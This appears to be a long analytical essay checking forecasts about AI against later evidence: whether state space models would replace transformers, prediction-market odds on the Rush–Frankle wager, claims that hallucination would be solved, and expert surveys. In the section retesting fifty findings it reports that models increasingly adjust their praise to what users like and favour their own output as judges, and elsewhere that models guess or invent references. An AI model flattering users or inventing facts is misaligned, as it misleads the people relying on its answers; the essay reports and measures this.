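
In January 2024 The Information, a technology news site, ran a headline asking whether state space models could "kill" large language models (LLMs). It called them perhaps the most promising challenger to transformers and wrote that nobody should be surprised if transformers soon lost their lustre. The headline wrongly equated LLMs with transformers. A state space model is a kind of layer, and the best-known models built with it are themselves LLMs that predict the next token, so their success would have replaced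 the transformer but not the LLM.

The idea comes from control engineering. The layer keeps a list of numbers, its state x, and updates it as each new token arrives. In the simplest form

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ and yₜ = C xₜ + D uₜ,

where uₜ represents the token that has just arrived, yₜ is the layer's output and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. Each token costs the same amount of work however long the text is, so doubling the text doubles the computation, while full attention would quadruple it. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao announced in December 2023, also lets some of the matrices depend on the input, so that the layer can choose what to keep. The weak point is the size of x, which stays fixed while the text grows.

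*State-space LLMs* (2023), in the newsletter Interconnects, made a more careful forecast. It did not predict that the new layers would "change everything in 2024", but presented them as a sign that in two to four years people would use different LLM architectures for different tasks. It also expected products like ChatGPT to run several types of language model. It noted that nobody had yet shown that such models could use graphics chips fully at large scale, keep their quality after fine-tuning or learn well from examples in a prompt. Mamba's developers had also compared it with Pythia, a family of models that was no longer the best available, which made Mamba's results look better. Dao told the newsletter that architecture affects how well a model does for a given amount of computing, but that data is still the biggest factor behind the best models.

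The forecast for 2024 was right, and the window for the rest runs to December 2027. Much of the evidence so far comes from *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a review of the alternatives to full attention. On 2 October 2025, no model in the top 10 of the Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, was known to use an alternative architecture. Only one hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, made the top 30 on any of the site's rankings. Among models of 14 to 70 billion weights, the reviewers found no competitor without full attention except Griffin, and the only serious rival was Jamba, which mixes Mamba layers with full attention. Jamba solved 59.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 95.8% for Qwen2.5, a transformer. The two also differ in training, so this gap isn't purely the effect of the layers. The newer layers have gained ground on phones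 and other small devices, where memory is limited.

In an update dated 13 May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues report that several new open models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Google's Gemma 4, rank near the top, some as high as the top 5 for web development and the top 20 for text. These are hybrids in a narrower sense, because they combine full attention with sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. None of the examples in the update uses state space layers. Fichtl and colleagues expect hybrids to keep catching up, but they do not expect a model built only from layers that need less computation to be at the frontier "for the foreseeable future". So architectures have become more varied, as *Interconnects* expected, but state space models have not displaced the transformer.

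### The Rush–Frankle wager

An earlier state space model, S4, prompted the best-known bet on the subject. In 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then moving to a professorship at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it. That date is less than four weeks away.

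Rush explained his side that October to a Stanford linguist, Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that nothing important was different. The data and the training had improved, but code from 2017 was still roughly right for the core of the model. He wanted to know whether that would still be true in another five years. S4 was doing well on various tasks, and he liked the idea that a small laboratory with a modest budget could develop something radically different. He said he was betting on "the exploration process of science".

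He also said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, collect the computing power and build the software, so they avoid major changes. Chipmakers design their hardware around the transformer, which makes even a better alternative harder to try. If this argument is right, the transformer could keep its lead for reasons that have little to do with how well it reasons, and the outcome of the bet would reflect the economics of training more than the merits of the designs. Rush called it as much a bet about the sociology of science as about language processing.

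Potts asked whether a diffusion model would count as a departure from the transformer, and Rush wasn't sure. Imagen, Google's image generator, placed a diffusion model on top of a transformer that read the text, and he did not think that this replaced the transformer. He also did not know how to classify a model made mostly of transformer blocks but trained as a diffusion model, and said he would have to talk to Frankle. The text diffusion model LLaDA is such a model, but the question needs to be settled only if a diffusion model leads most benchmarks.

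Based on the evidence as of May 2026, Frankle should win comfortably. Most leading models relied on full attention, and the new hybrids near the top used two kinds of attention, which makes them "transformer-like" on any ordinary reading. Some uncertainty remains because the largest companies publish little about how their models work, so the two men will have to rely on what is publicly known.

### Why the forecasting sites disagreed

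Two public forecasting sites have followed the question, and their forecasts differ considerably. Metaculus combines probabilities that people submit. Its question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024) asks about the same date as the wager. The combined forecast that transformers would still lead was 90% in September 2025, from 16 people, and 98% by November, from 19. On Manifold, people trade shares with play money, and the price serves as the probability. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* copies the wording of the wager. Its probability was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026, with 129 traders.

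The different dates cannot explain the gap, since the Manifold figure from April was still far below the Metaculus figure from the previous November. The term "transformer-like" may explain part of it. On its face, the term is broader than "transformer models", so Manifold's price should have been higher than the Metaculus forecast. The lower price suggests that traders worried about how the market would be resolved. The market follows a private bet with few details, so traders had to guess how two people would apply a vague term as well as what the best model would be.

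Their comments support this. One trader asked whether mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks and are used in a good number of leading systems, count as transformers. Another reported asking Rush, who said that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Someone else asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and no ruling appears beside the question. A trader who thinks that a hybrid will lead, and that Rush and Frankle might call it something new, has a reason to bet against the transformer without expecting it to disappear. One trader who had bet against it dropped the bet for a different reason, having decided that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

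Doubts about the rules may not explain the whole gap. At a price of 64, a trader who believed the Metaculus figure of 98% could expect a gain of about 53% in nine months. Nobody closed the gap, perhaps because the winnings are play money and few people were watching. The Metaculus figure also came from a small group of 19 people, so a few new or revised forecasts can move it by several points.

Another Manifold market, created by the AI researcher Leo Gao, has clearer rules. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts a modified transformer as a transformer if it is still recognisable as one. To end the transformer's lead, a new design would have to differ from it at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks, the older designs it replaced in language processing. If the result is too close to call, the transformer wins.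 In December 2024, the market put the probability that transformers would still lead at 68%. In December 2025, days or weeks before the deadline, it was 97%.

Even with clear rules, Manifold's traders were not nearly certain a year in advance. The price then was close to the wager market's, which suggests that they either thought a change within a year was quite possible or underrated the status quo. One market's outcome can't show that 68% was a bad forecast, because events with that probability should happen about two times in three.

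Three smaller markets cover related events. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* concerns models that handle images or sound as well as text, and its creator alone will decide the result. In Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a diffusion language model or a significant fusion of a transformer with other components counts as a change. The third market is on whether transformers will lose their dominance before 2028. The table gives the chance that the transformer keeps its place, which for the last two markets is 100% minus the market price.

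| Manifold market | How a hybrid counts | Transformer keeps its place | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model, start of 2026 | Transformer, if recognisable | 97% (December 2025) | 70 |
| Best multimodal model, end of 2027 | Transformer, if its changes are on a list | 63% (September 2025) | 10 |
| Significant new architecture by end of 2026 | New, if the fusion is significant | 72% (May 2026) | 22 |
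| Loss of dominance before 2028 | Transformer | 84% | 5 |

The 72% also includes the case in which a new architecture appears but is not significantly better than earlier LLMs, because that market requires a gain in performance too. The transformer's chances differ by 21 points between the two markets that run to the end of 2027. The markets' rules differ a little, but one market has ten traders and the other has five, so one person's opinion could account for much of the difference.

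In these markets, a new model could make far fewer errors without counting as a replacement for the transformer. For example, where the rules class a hybrid as a transformer, a hybrid that made a tenth as many mistakes would not count as a replacement.

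## Predictions that hallucination would be solved, checked against measurements

Some forecasters have predicted that AI will make fewer errors without saying what kind of model will achieve this. These predictions matter because anyone who builds a new kind of AI will have to compare it with the language models of the day. The fewer errors those models make, the harder it will be for a successor to cut them by a factor of ten.

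### Four claims

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that LLM hallucinations would largely disappear by 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that the problem would be much improved within about two years. Both ran companies that offered chatbots, so they had a reason to sound confident, and neither specified a test for his prediction.

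*AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reports a prediction by Raza Habib, who ran Humanloop, a start-up working on the training of language models. At a panel in London that April, he was asked how long a solution would take and answered, "Within a year." He said that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" after pre-training, meaning that their confidence in an answer matches how often they are right, but that training them on human preferences then undoes this. By this argument, the knowledge is already in the model and the remaining job is to preserve it. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, Habib was predicting grind more than insight, which should make the date easier to get right. He also thought that models could be useful without a solution, because people are used to software that makes mistakes.

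Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, took the opposite view. In August 2023 she told the Associated Press that hallucination "isn't fixable" and is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases".

### A market on a fix by the end of 2025

Bender's remark prompted a Manifold market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* On 3 November 2025, with 708 traders, the price implied an 8% chance. Traders had been more hopeful earlier, when one bet moved the price from 33% to 31%.

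The market's creator had offered two standards that could easily have given different answers. The market would resolve as no if the creator could copy somebody's prompt and get a hallucination, but as yes if a reputable article showed that hallucinations had fallen by 95% or more. One trader asked whether the 95% drop would be measured against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or the model just before the new one, a choice that could have decided the result.

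Every leading model still invented facts at the end of 2025, so the strict standard was clearly not met. The looser standard required a twentyfold drop and was also a long way off. OpenAI reported an almost threefold drop on SimpleQA that year, but it came mostly from models declining to answer.

The creator also ruled that a ChatGPT made of "LLM + other stuff" would count as a fix, but a system with no LLM would not. The market was therefore a bet on whether developers could solve the problem while still using LLMs, and traders were nearly sure that this would not happen in time. Some traders doubted that "solved" had a clear meaning. One argued that a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admits ignorance is more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1% of the time. Another replied that such a cautious model would answer only trivial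 questions.

### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

A benchmark that counts abstentions separately can show which kind of system developers are building. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched one in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative documents, and each has one short, exact answer. The models cannot search the web, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

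A separate language model then puts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a certain kind of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of questions in these four groups, then

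accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis first called the net score the Omniscience Index. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it. This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with the confidence threshold t set at 0.5, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. On tests that score abstentions and wrong answers as zero, any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

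The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model in the paper, got 36% of questions right and had a net score of 4.8, so it got about 31% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore 48%, or 31 out of the remaining 64. Of the definite answers it gave, about 46% were wrong, or 31 out of 67. The two figures are close in this case, but they can differ widely.

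The net score has a different weakness, since a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and finished fourth of the 36 models in the paper. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, made the same point by reporting that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's newest model had taken the lead with 13 points, mainly because it knew more.

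### From 94% to 4.2%

Hallucination rates reported on this benchmark in 2026 range from 4.2% to 94%. *Bigger models are not the way* (Shrimpton, 2026), a blog post from June, gives the 94% figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, and cites Artificial Analysis. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a news article from November, gives the 4.2% figure for Google's model.

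Both figures have the same kind of total as their denominator. The formula above appears in the 2025 paper, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page as it stood in September 2026, and on the current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The current page lists Carbon at 4% with its reasoning set to medium, which matches Voss's figure after rounding.

However, the two figures come from different sets of questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy to tell models apart, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Carbon got its low rate on this harder version. The total also differs between models, because each fails a different number of questions.

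Shrimpton correctly explains the 94% as a share of the questions DeepSeek V4 Pro could not answer. The model admitted not knowing in only about 6% of those cases. Voss writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which overstates its errors, because the rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. According to Voss, 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore failed on at most 55% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to at most 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of 55%), or about one in 43. For comparison, a model with 40% accuracy and a 94% hallucination rate would get 56% of all questions wrong.

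The 94% and 4.2% rates come from different companies' models, so the gap between them does not measure five months of progress, either. The first model almost always guessed when it did not know, and the second almost always held back. In June alone, according to Shrimpton, the rates were 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights.

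A low rate can also come from knowing very little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%. In the original paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Carbon, by contrast, combines a very low rate with substantial knowledge. When Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in late October, Carbon had the best result on this benchmark of any model the company had tested.

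### How far errors fell in a year

The published scores allow a rough comparison over thirteen months. The figures for wrong answers in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from each model's accuracy and either its net score or its hallucination rate. "Share of definite answers that are wrong" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of right and wrong answers, excluding partially correct ones.

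| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Share of definite answers that are wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 26% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | about 57% |

GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 make the fairest comparison because they gave definite answers to nearly the same share of the questions, 88% and 91%. The share of those answers that were wrong fell from 56% to 13%, a factor of about four. Fable 5.2 also faced harder questions, so the true improvement is probably larger. The gain came from answering more questions correctly, not from abstaining more often.

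But its hallucination rate is higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus, even though it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. The remaining questions are the ones it finds hardest, and it still guesses on more than half of them. Anyone who compared only the hallucination rates would conclude that Anthropic's models had become worse.

Google's recent models improved in a different way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent. Argon and Carbon both have hallucination rates of about 4%. If Carbon got 45% of the questions right and 2.3% wrong, about 5% of its definite answers would be wrong, or less if its accuracy was higher. That is roughly a tenth of the share for Claude 4.1 Opus. However, Carbon may have answered fewer questions than Opus, so the comparison is not at fixed coverage.

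Several checks support the benchmark's scores. Newer training data gave newer models little advantage, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025. Developers could have trained on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Repeated runs of the same model gave nearly the same result. The benchmark does not cover long answers or conversations. It also tests models without web search, so it probably understates their reliability in products that look things up.

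It is less clear whether models have become better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measures this from models' behaviour rather than their self-reports. In all four pairs tested, the newer model scored higher than an older one from the same family, by 0.052 on average. But if newer and older models were equally good, all four pairs would still favour the same side with a probability of 0.125, so no result from four pairs could have met the usual threshold of 0.05. Another four planned pairs dropped out, for example because the provider no longer offered DeepSeek-V3.

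### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

Better recall and better abstention would not remove every kind of error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use facts that they demonstrably have. Each question in one set of 2,925 gave a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description that fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein might end by saying that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The right answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein.

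Across eight setups, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. In many of the failed cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had the knowledge but did not apply it to the comparison. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* found the same pattern in two small models.

Another set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there too. The error rates on these questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

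The researchers attribute such errors to frequency. Pre-training data pairs short distances with walking far more often than it includes this exception, so the common association can outweigh the decisive detail in the prompt. Their mathematical argument makes the strong assumption that the prompt does not change how plausible the two competing cues are, and they say that models may avoid the error if the two cues appeared together in their training data. The theory therefore does not show that language models must keep making these mistakes. The tenfold difference between Gemini and DeepSeek on the everyday questions also suggests that training and model quality matter a great deal, since both are language models.

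### Fifty findings, retested

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) covered more than the one kind of error that a benchmark follows. They chose 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave, most of them about flaws, and repeated the original tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to each result by release date.

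They then compared the effect that the trend predicted for September 2026 with the one in the original paper, on a scale where 1 means the effect is as strong as before and 0 means it is gone. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

Most of the expired findings described failures of ability. Newer models no longer make the old mistakes when counting letters, doing arithmetic in unusual number bases or finding a fact in the middle of a long text, and they less often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired. Several findings about false statements only weakened, including that models invent the names of software packages and hallucinate in specialised subjects. Two findings about judgement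 got stronger. Models increasingly prefer their own output when they act as judges, and they adjust their praise to what the user likes.

Gubailovsky (2026), in *AI models no longer make up references*, an article for the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports that flaws disappeared an average of about 16 months after publication. A habit of reasoning for too long about simple arithmetic disappeared fastest, in six weeks, while a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years. But the average covers only the flaws that disappeared. About 60% of all the flaws were still visible two years after publication, so a newly described flaw is more likely than not to last longer than 16 months. The average is also biased downward because a flaw described in late 2025 had less than a year to disappear, and could be included only if it did so quickly.

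There are other reasons not to read the 44% as the chance that any given weakness will disappear. Researchers cite striking failures most often, and developers who read the same papers can train their models to avoid those failures. A finding also counts as expired when the trend has fallen far enough, even if some models still show the effect. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating a published flaw as a permanent property of language models, because the 20 models came from eight developers and the failures faded without a change of paradigm.

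The hallucination rate in a new paper often describes a model that its developer has already replaced more than once. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that in 1,864 studies comparing language models, the models were a median of 474 days old (about 15.6 months) when the studies appeared online. In 2026, more than two-thirds of the model evaluations covered models at least a year old. This delay adds to the one that Queen and Zou measured, which starts at publication.

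### Do new models still invent references?

Invented references were among the most famous early hallucinations. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote short literature reviews in which 55% of the cited works did not exist. When Queen and Zou repeated the study with the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. In a blog post, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets Queen and Zou's results as showing that the best models' rate of invented references is at or near zero.

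A study from September 2026 seems to contradict this. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes, almost the same as ChatGPT's rate in 2023. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

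Much of the difference comes from the choice of models. Topaz and colleagues included systems released as early as March 2023 and several small ones. Ministral 3B, which had the worst result, is tiny by current standards. Among their five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were inventions. Their newest model dates from May 2026, while Queen and Zou's panel runs to September and includes newer generations from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The two models Queen and Zou single out did not exist when Topaz and colleagues finished choosing theirs.

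The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model writing a literature review can choose which papers to cite and can stick to famous ones it remembers well. The models that Topaz and colleagues tested had to find a paper for one particular sentence and give the paper's title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers had removed was itself a published fabrication, so there was no original paper to recall. A model could still have cited a different, real paper that fitted the sentence, or declined to give one. The prompts asked for complete details, which may have encouraged guessing, and the models could not search the web.

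Neither study alone can show how much of the gap comes from newer models and how much from the easier task. Separating the two effects would require testing GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the biomedical passages. The improvement within the biomedical study suggests that newer models would do better there too, but the 2026 models' rate of 35% is far from zero.

The study also shows why abstentions should be counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time, yet only 13.0% of its references were invented.

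A reference to a real paper can still contain errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. When these references named individual authors, Opus 4.6 gave the right ones 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%. The typical mistake was to name the first author correctly and make up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. Queen and Zou's retest concerns works that do not exist, so a model could pass it and still make many errors like these.

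*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The number rose sharply as researchers took up language models. It mostly reflects the models of 2024 and 2025 and how carefully authors checked their output, so it is poor evidence about the best models of December 2026. It does show that total harm can grow while the error rate falls, if use grows faster.

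### How the four claims did

Suleyman was wrong about when hallucination would largely disappear. In November 2025 the leading models still gave about as many wrong answers as right ones on difficult questions. His description may now fit Gemini 4 Carbon on one benchmark, where it answered at most 2.3% of the questions wrongly, but it does not fit models that invent a third of their biomedical references.

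Altman's claim was weaker and more accurate. Two years after he made it, in the second half of 2025, OpenAI's newest models abstained much more often and gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. But GPT-5 still got about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, and no common test measured the 2023 and 2025 models in the same way. "Much better" was arguably true of some tasks by his date and is clearly true of most by the end of 2026, so he was right about the direction but slightly early.

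Habib's deadline passed in April 2025 without a solution. Carbon's low hallucination rate has since shown that developers can train a language model to withhold nearly all the answers it would get wrong, as he expected. Google has not shown that it did this by preserving the calibration that models have after pre-training, so the result does not confirm his explanation. Simon's prediction about chess also came true, but decades late, while Habib's may turn out to be off by a few years.

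Bender's claim is the hardest to grade because "fixable" can mean two things. If it means that language models will never make an error, no benchmark could refute her, because a finite test cannot prove that a model never fails. If she meant that errors would stay too common for the uses that companies proposed, the evidence is increasingly against her. The share of wrong answers on difficult questions fell by about three quarters in thirteen months, and the best models rarely invent references in a literature review. She could still be right about uses where even a few errors in a hundred are too many, such as medical advice that no doctor checks.

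All of this happened within the paradigm that the proposed successors are supposed to replace, and it raises the standard they have to meet. To cut GPT-5's error rate by a factor of ten while answering the same share of questions, a new system had to be wrong in at most 5.6% of its definite answers. To do the same to Claude Fable 5.2, it would have to be wrong in at most 1.3% while answering about nine questions in ten, without looking anything up.

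## How accurate expert surveys and forecasting tournaments have been

The organisers of surveys and tournaments fix their questions in advance, so the results are a fairer test than the early record. Most of their AI questions are about how capable it will become, and very few are about the method behind it.

### The AAAI survey

In a survey AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In a passage quoted by Machine Learning Times, AAAI took this as a sign of doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient.

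Two-thirds of the 475 people in the survey worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

Press reports narrowed the question from "current AI approaches" to LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% doubted that scaling up LLMs would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, though the article refers to existing AI systems. Current approaches also include image networks, game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning and arguably the world models that LeCun favours.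 Anyone who doubts that scaling up any of these will produce AGI must also doubt it of LLMs, so the press version follows from the answers. But the answers don't show that respondents blamed language models in particular, or that they expected another existing approach to do better.

A researcher who expects AGI from an LLM with a better memory and a symbolic checker could also have answered "unlikely", because the question was about "scaling up" and that system would need more than scale. The question gave no date and was about general ability, not error rates, so the answers are weak evidence about when reasoning will become reliable.

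In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents, or about 160 people, thought that symbolic methods must make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. This includes the 24.8% who put the share at three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less. Yet only 23.7% thought that a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% thought that it had to guarantee correct results. Many respondents apparently saw symbolic methods as necessary for reaching the human level but not as part of what reasoning is. AAAI lists as an open question whether human-level reasoning will take breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

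Around 60% of respondents disagreed that factual errors, or the wider problem of trustworthiness, would soon be solved. At the end of 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The sceptics have been right so far, since leading models still state falsehoods. But the survey set no deadline for "soon" and did not ask how far error rates would fall, so respondents who correctly expected the problem to remain could still have been surprised by how much models have improved since. Respondents strongly supported research on new architectures, which 73% rated important or very important, but 70% also rated external fact-checking tools that highly.

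### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some participants were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

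| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Giving 9% to something that then happens is not necessarily a mistake, because such things should happen about one time in eleven. Giving low probabilities to four things that all happen looks more like one. If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. But they were closely related, because better language models produced all of them. The table is therefore closer to one large misjudgement than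 to four, which limits how far anyone can generalise from it.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not consistently underestimate new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

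Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, their members did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

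Forecasters in earlier contests had the same problem with AI benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in 2021 with professional forecasters. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far higher. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023, apparently adjusting for that miss. The results fell close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

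Surveys of AI researchers have also predicted progress too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, by which time models could already do it. The wording of a question can also change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues point out that the second also depends on companies deploying the technology, though deployment alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

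### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute has been surveying a fixed panel since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its 339 experts as leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the survey of August and September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, and only one had been solved at the time. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

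In November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported that month. The forecast for 2027 looks badly wrong, but some respondents may have had the prize in mind as much as the proof. Many who gave low figures pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 nearly impossible. If the forecast event is the award, it cannot happen before November 2028. Their low figures are therefore an imperfect measure of what they thought AI could do in mathematics.

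The panel's forecasts for coding have no such ambiguity. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had between them already solved three. The institute acknowledges that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

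The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the forecasts its panel made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

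A shorter-term question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes with a given success rate. At 80% success, the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

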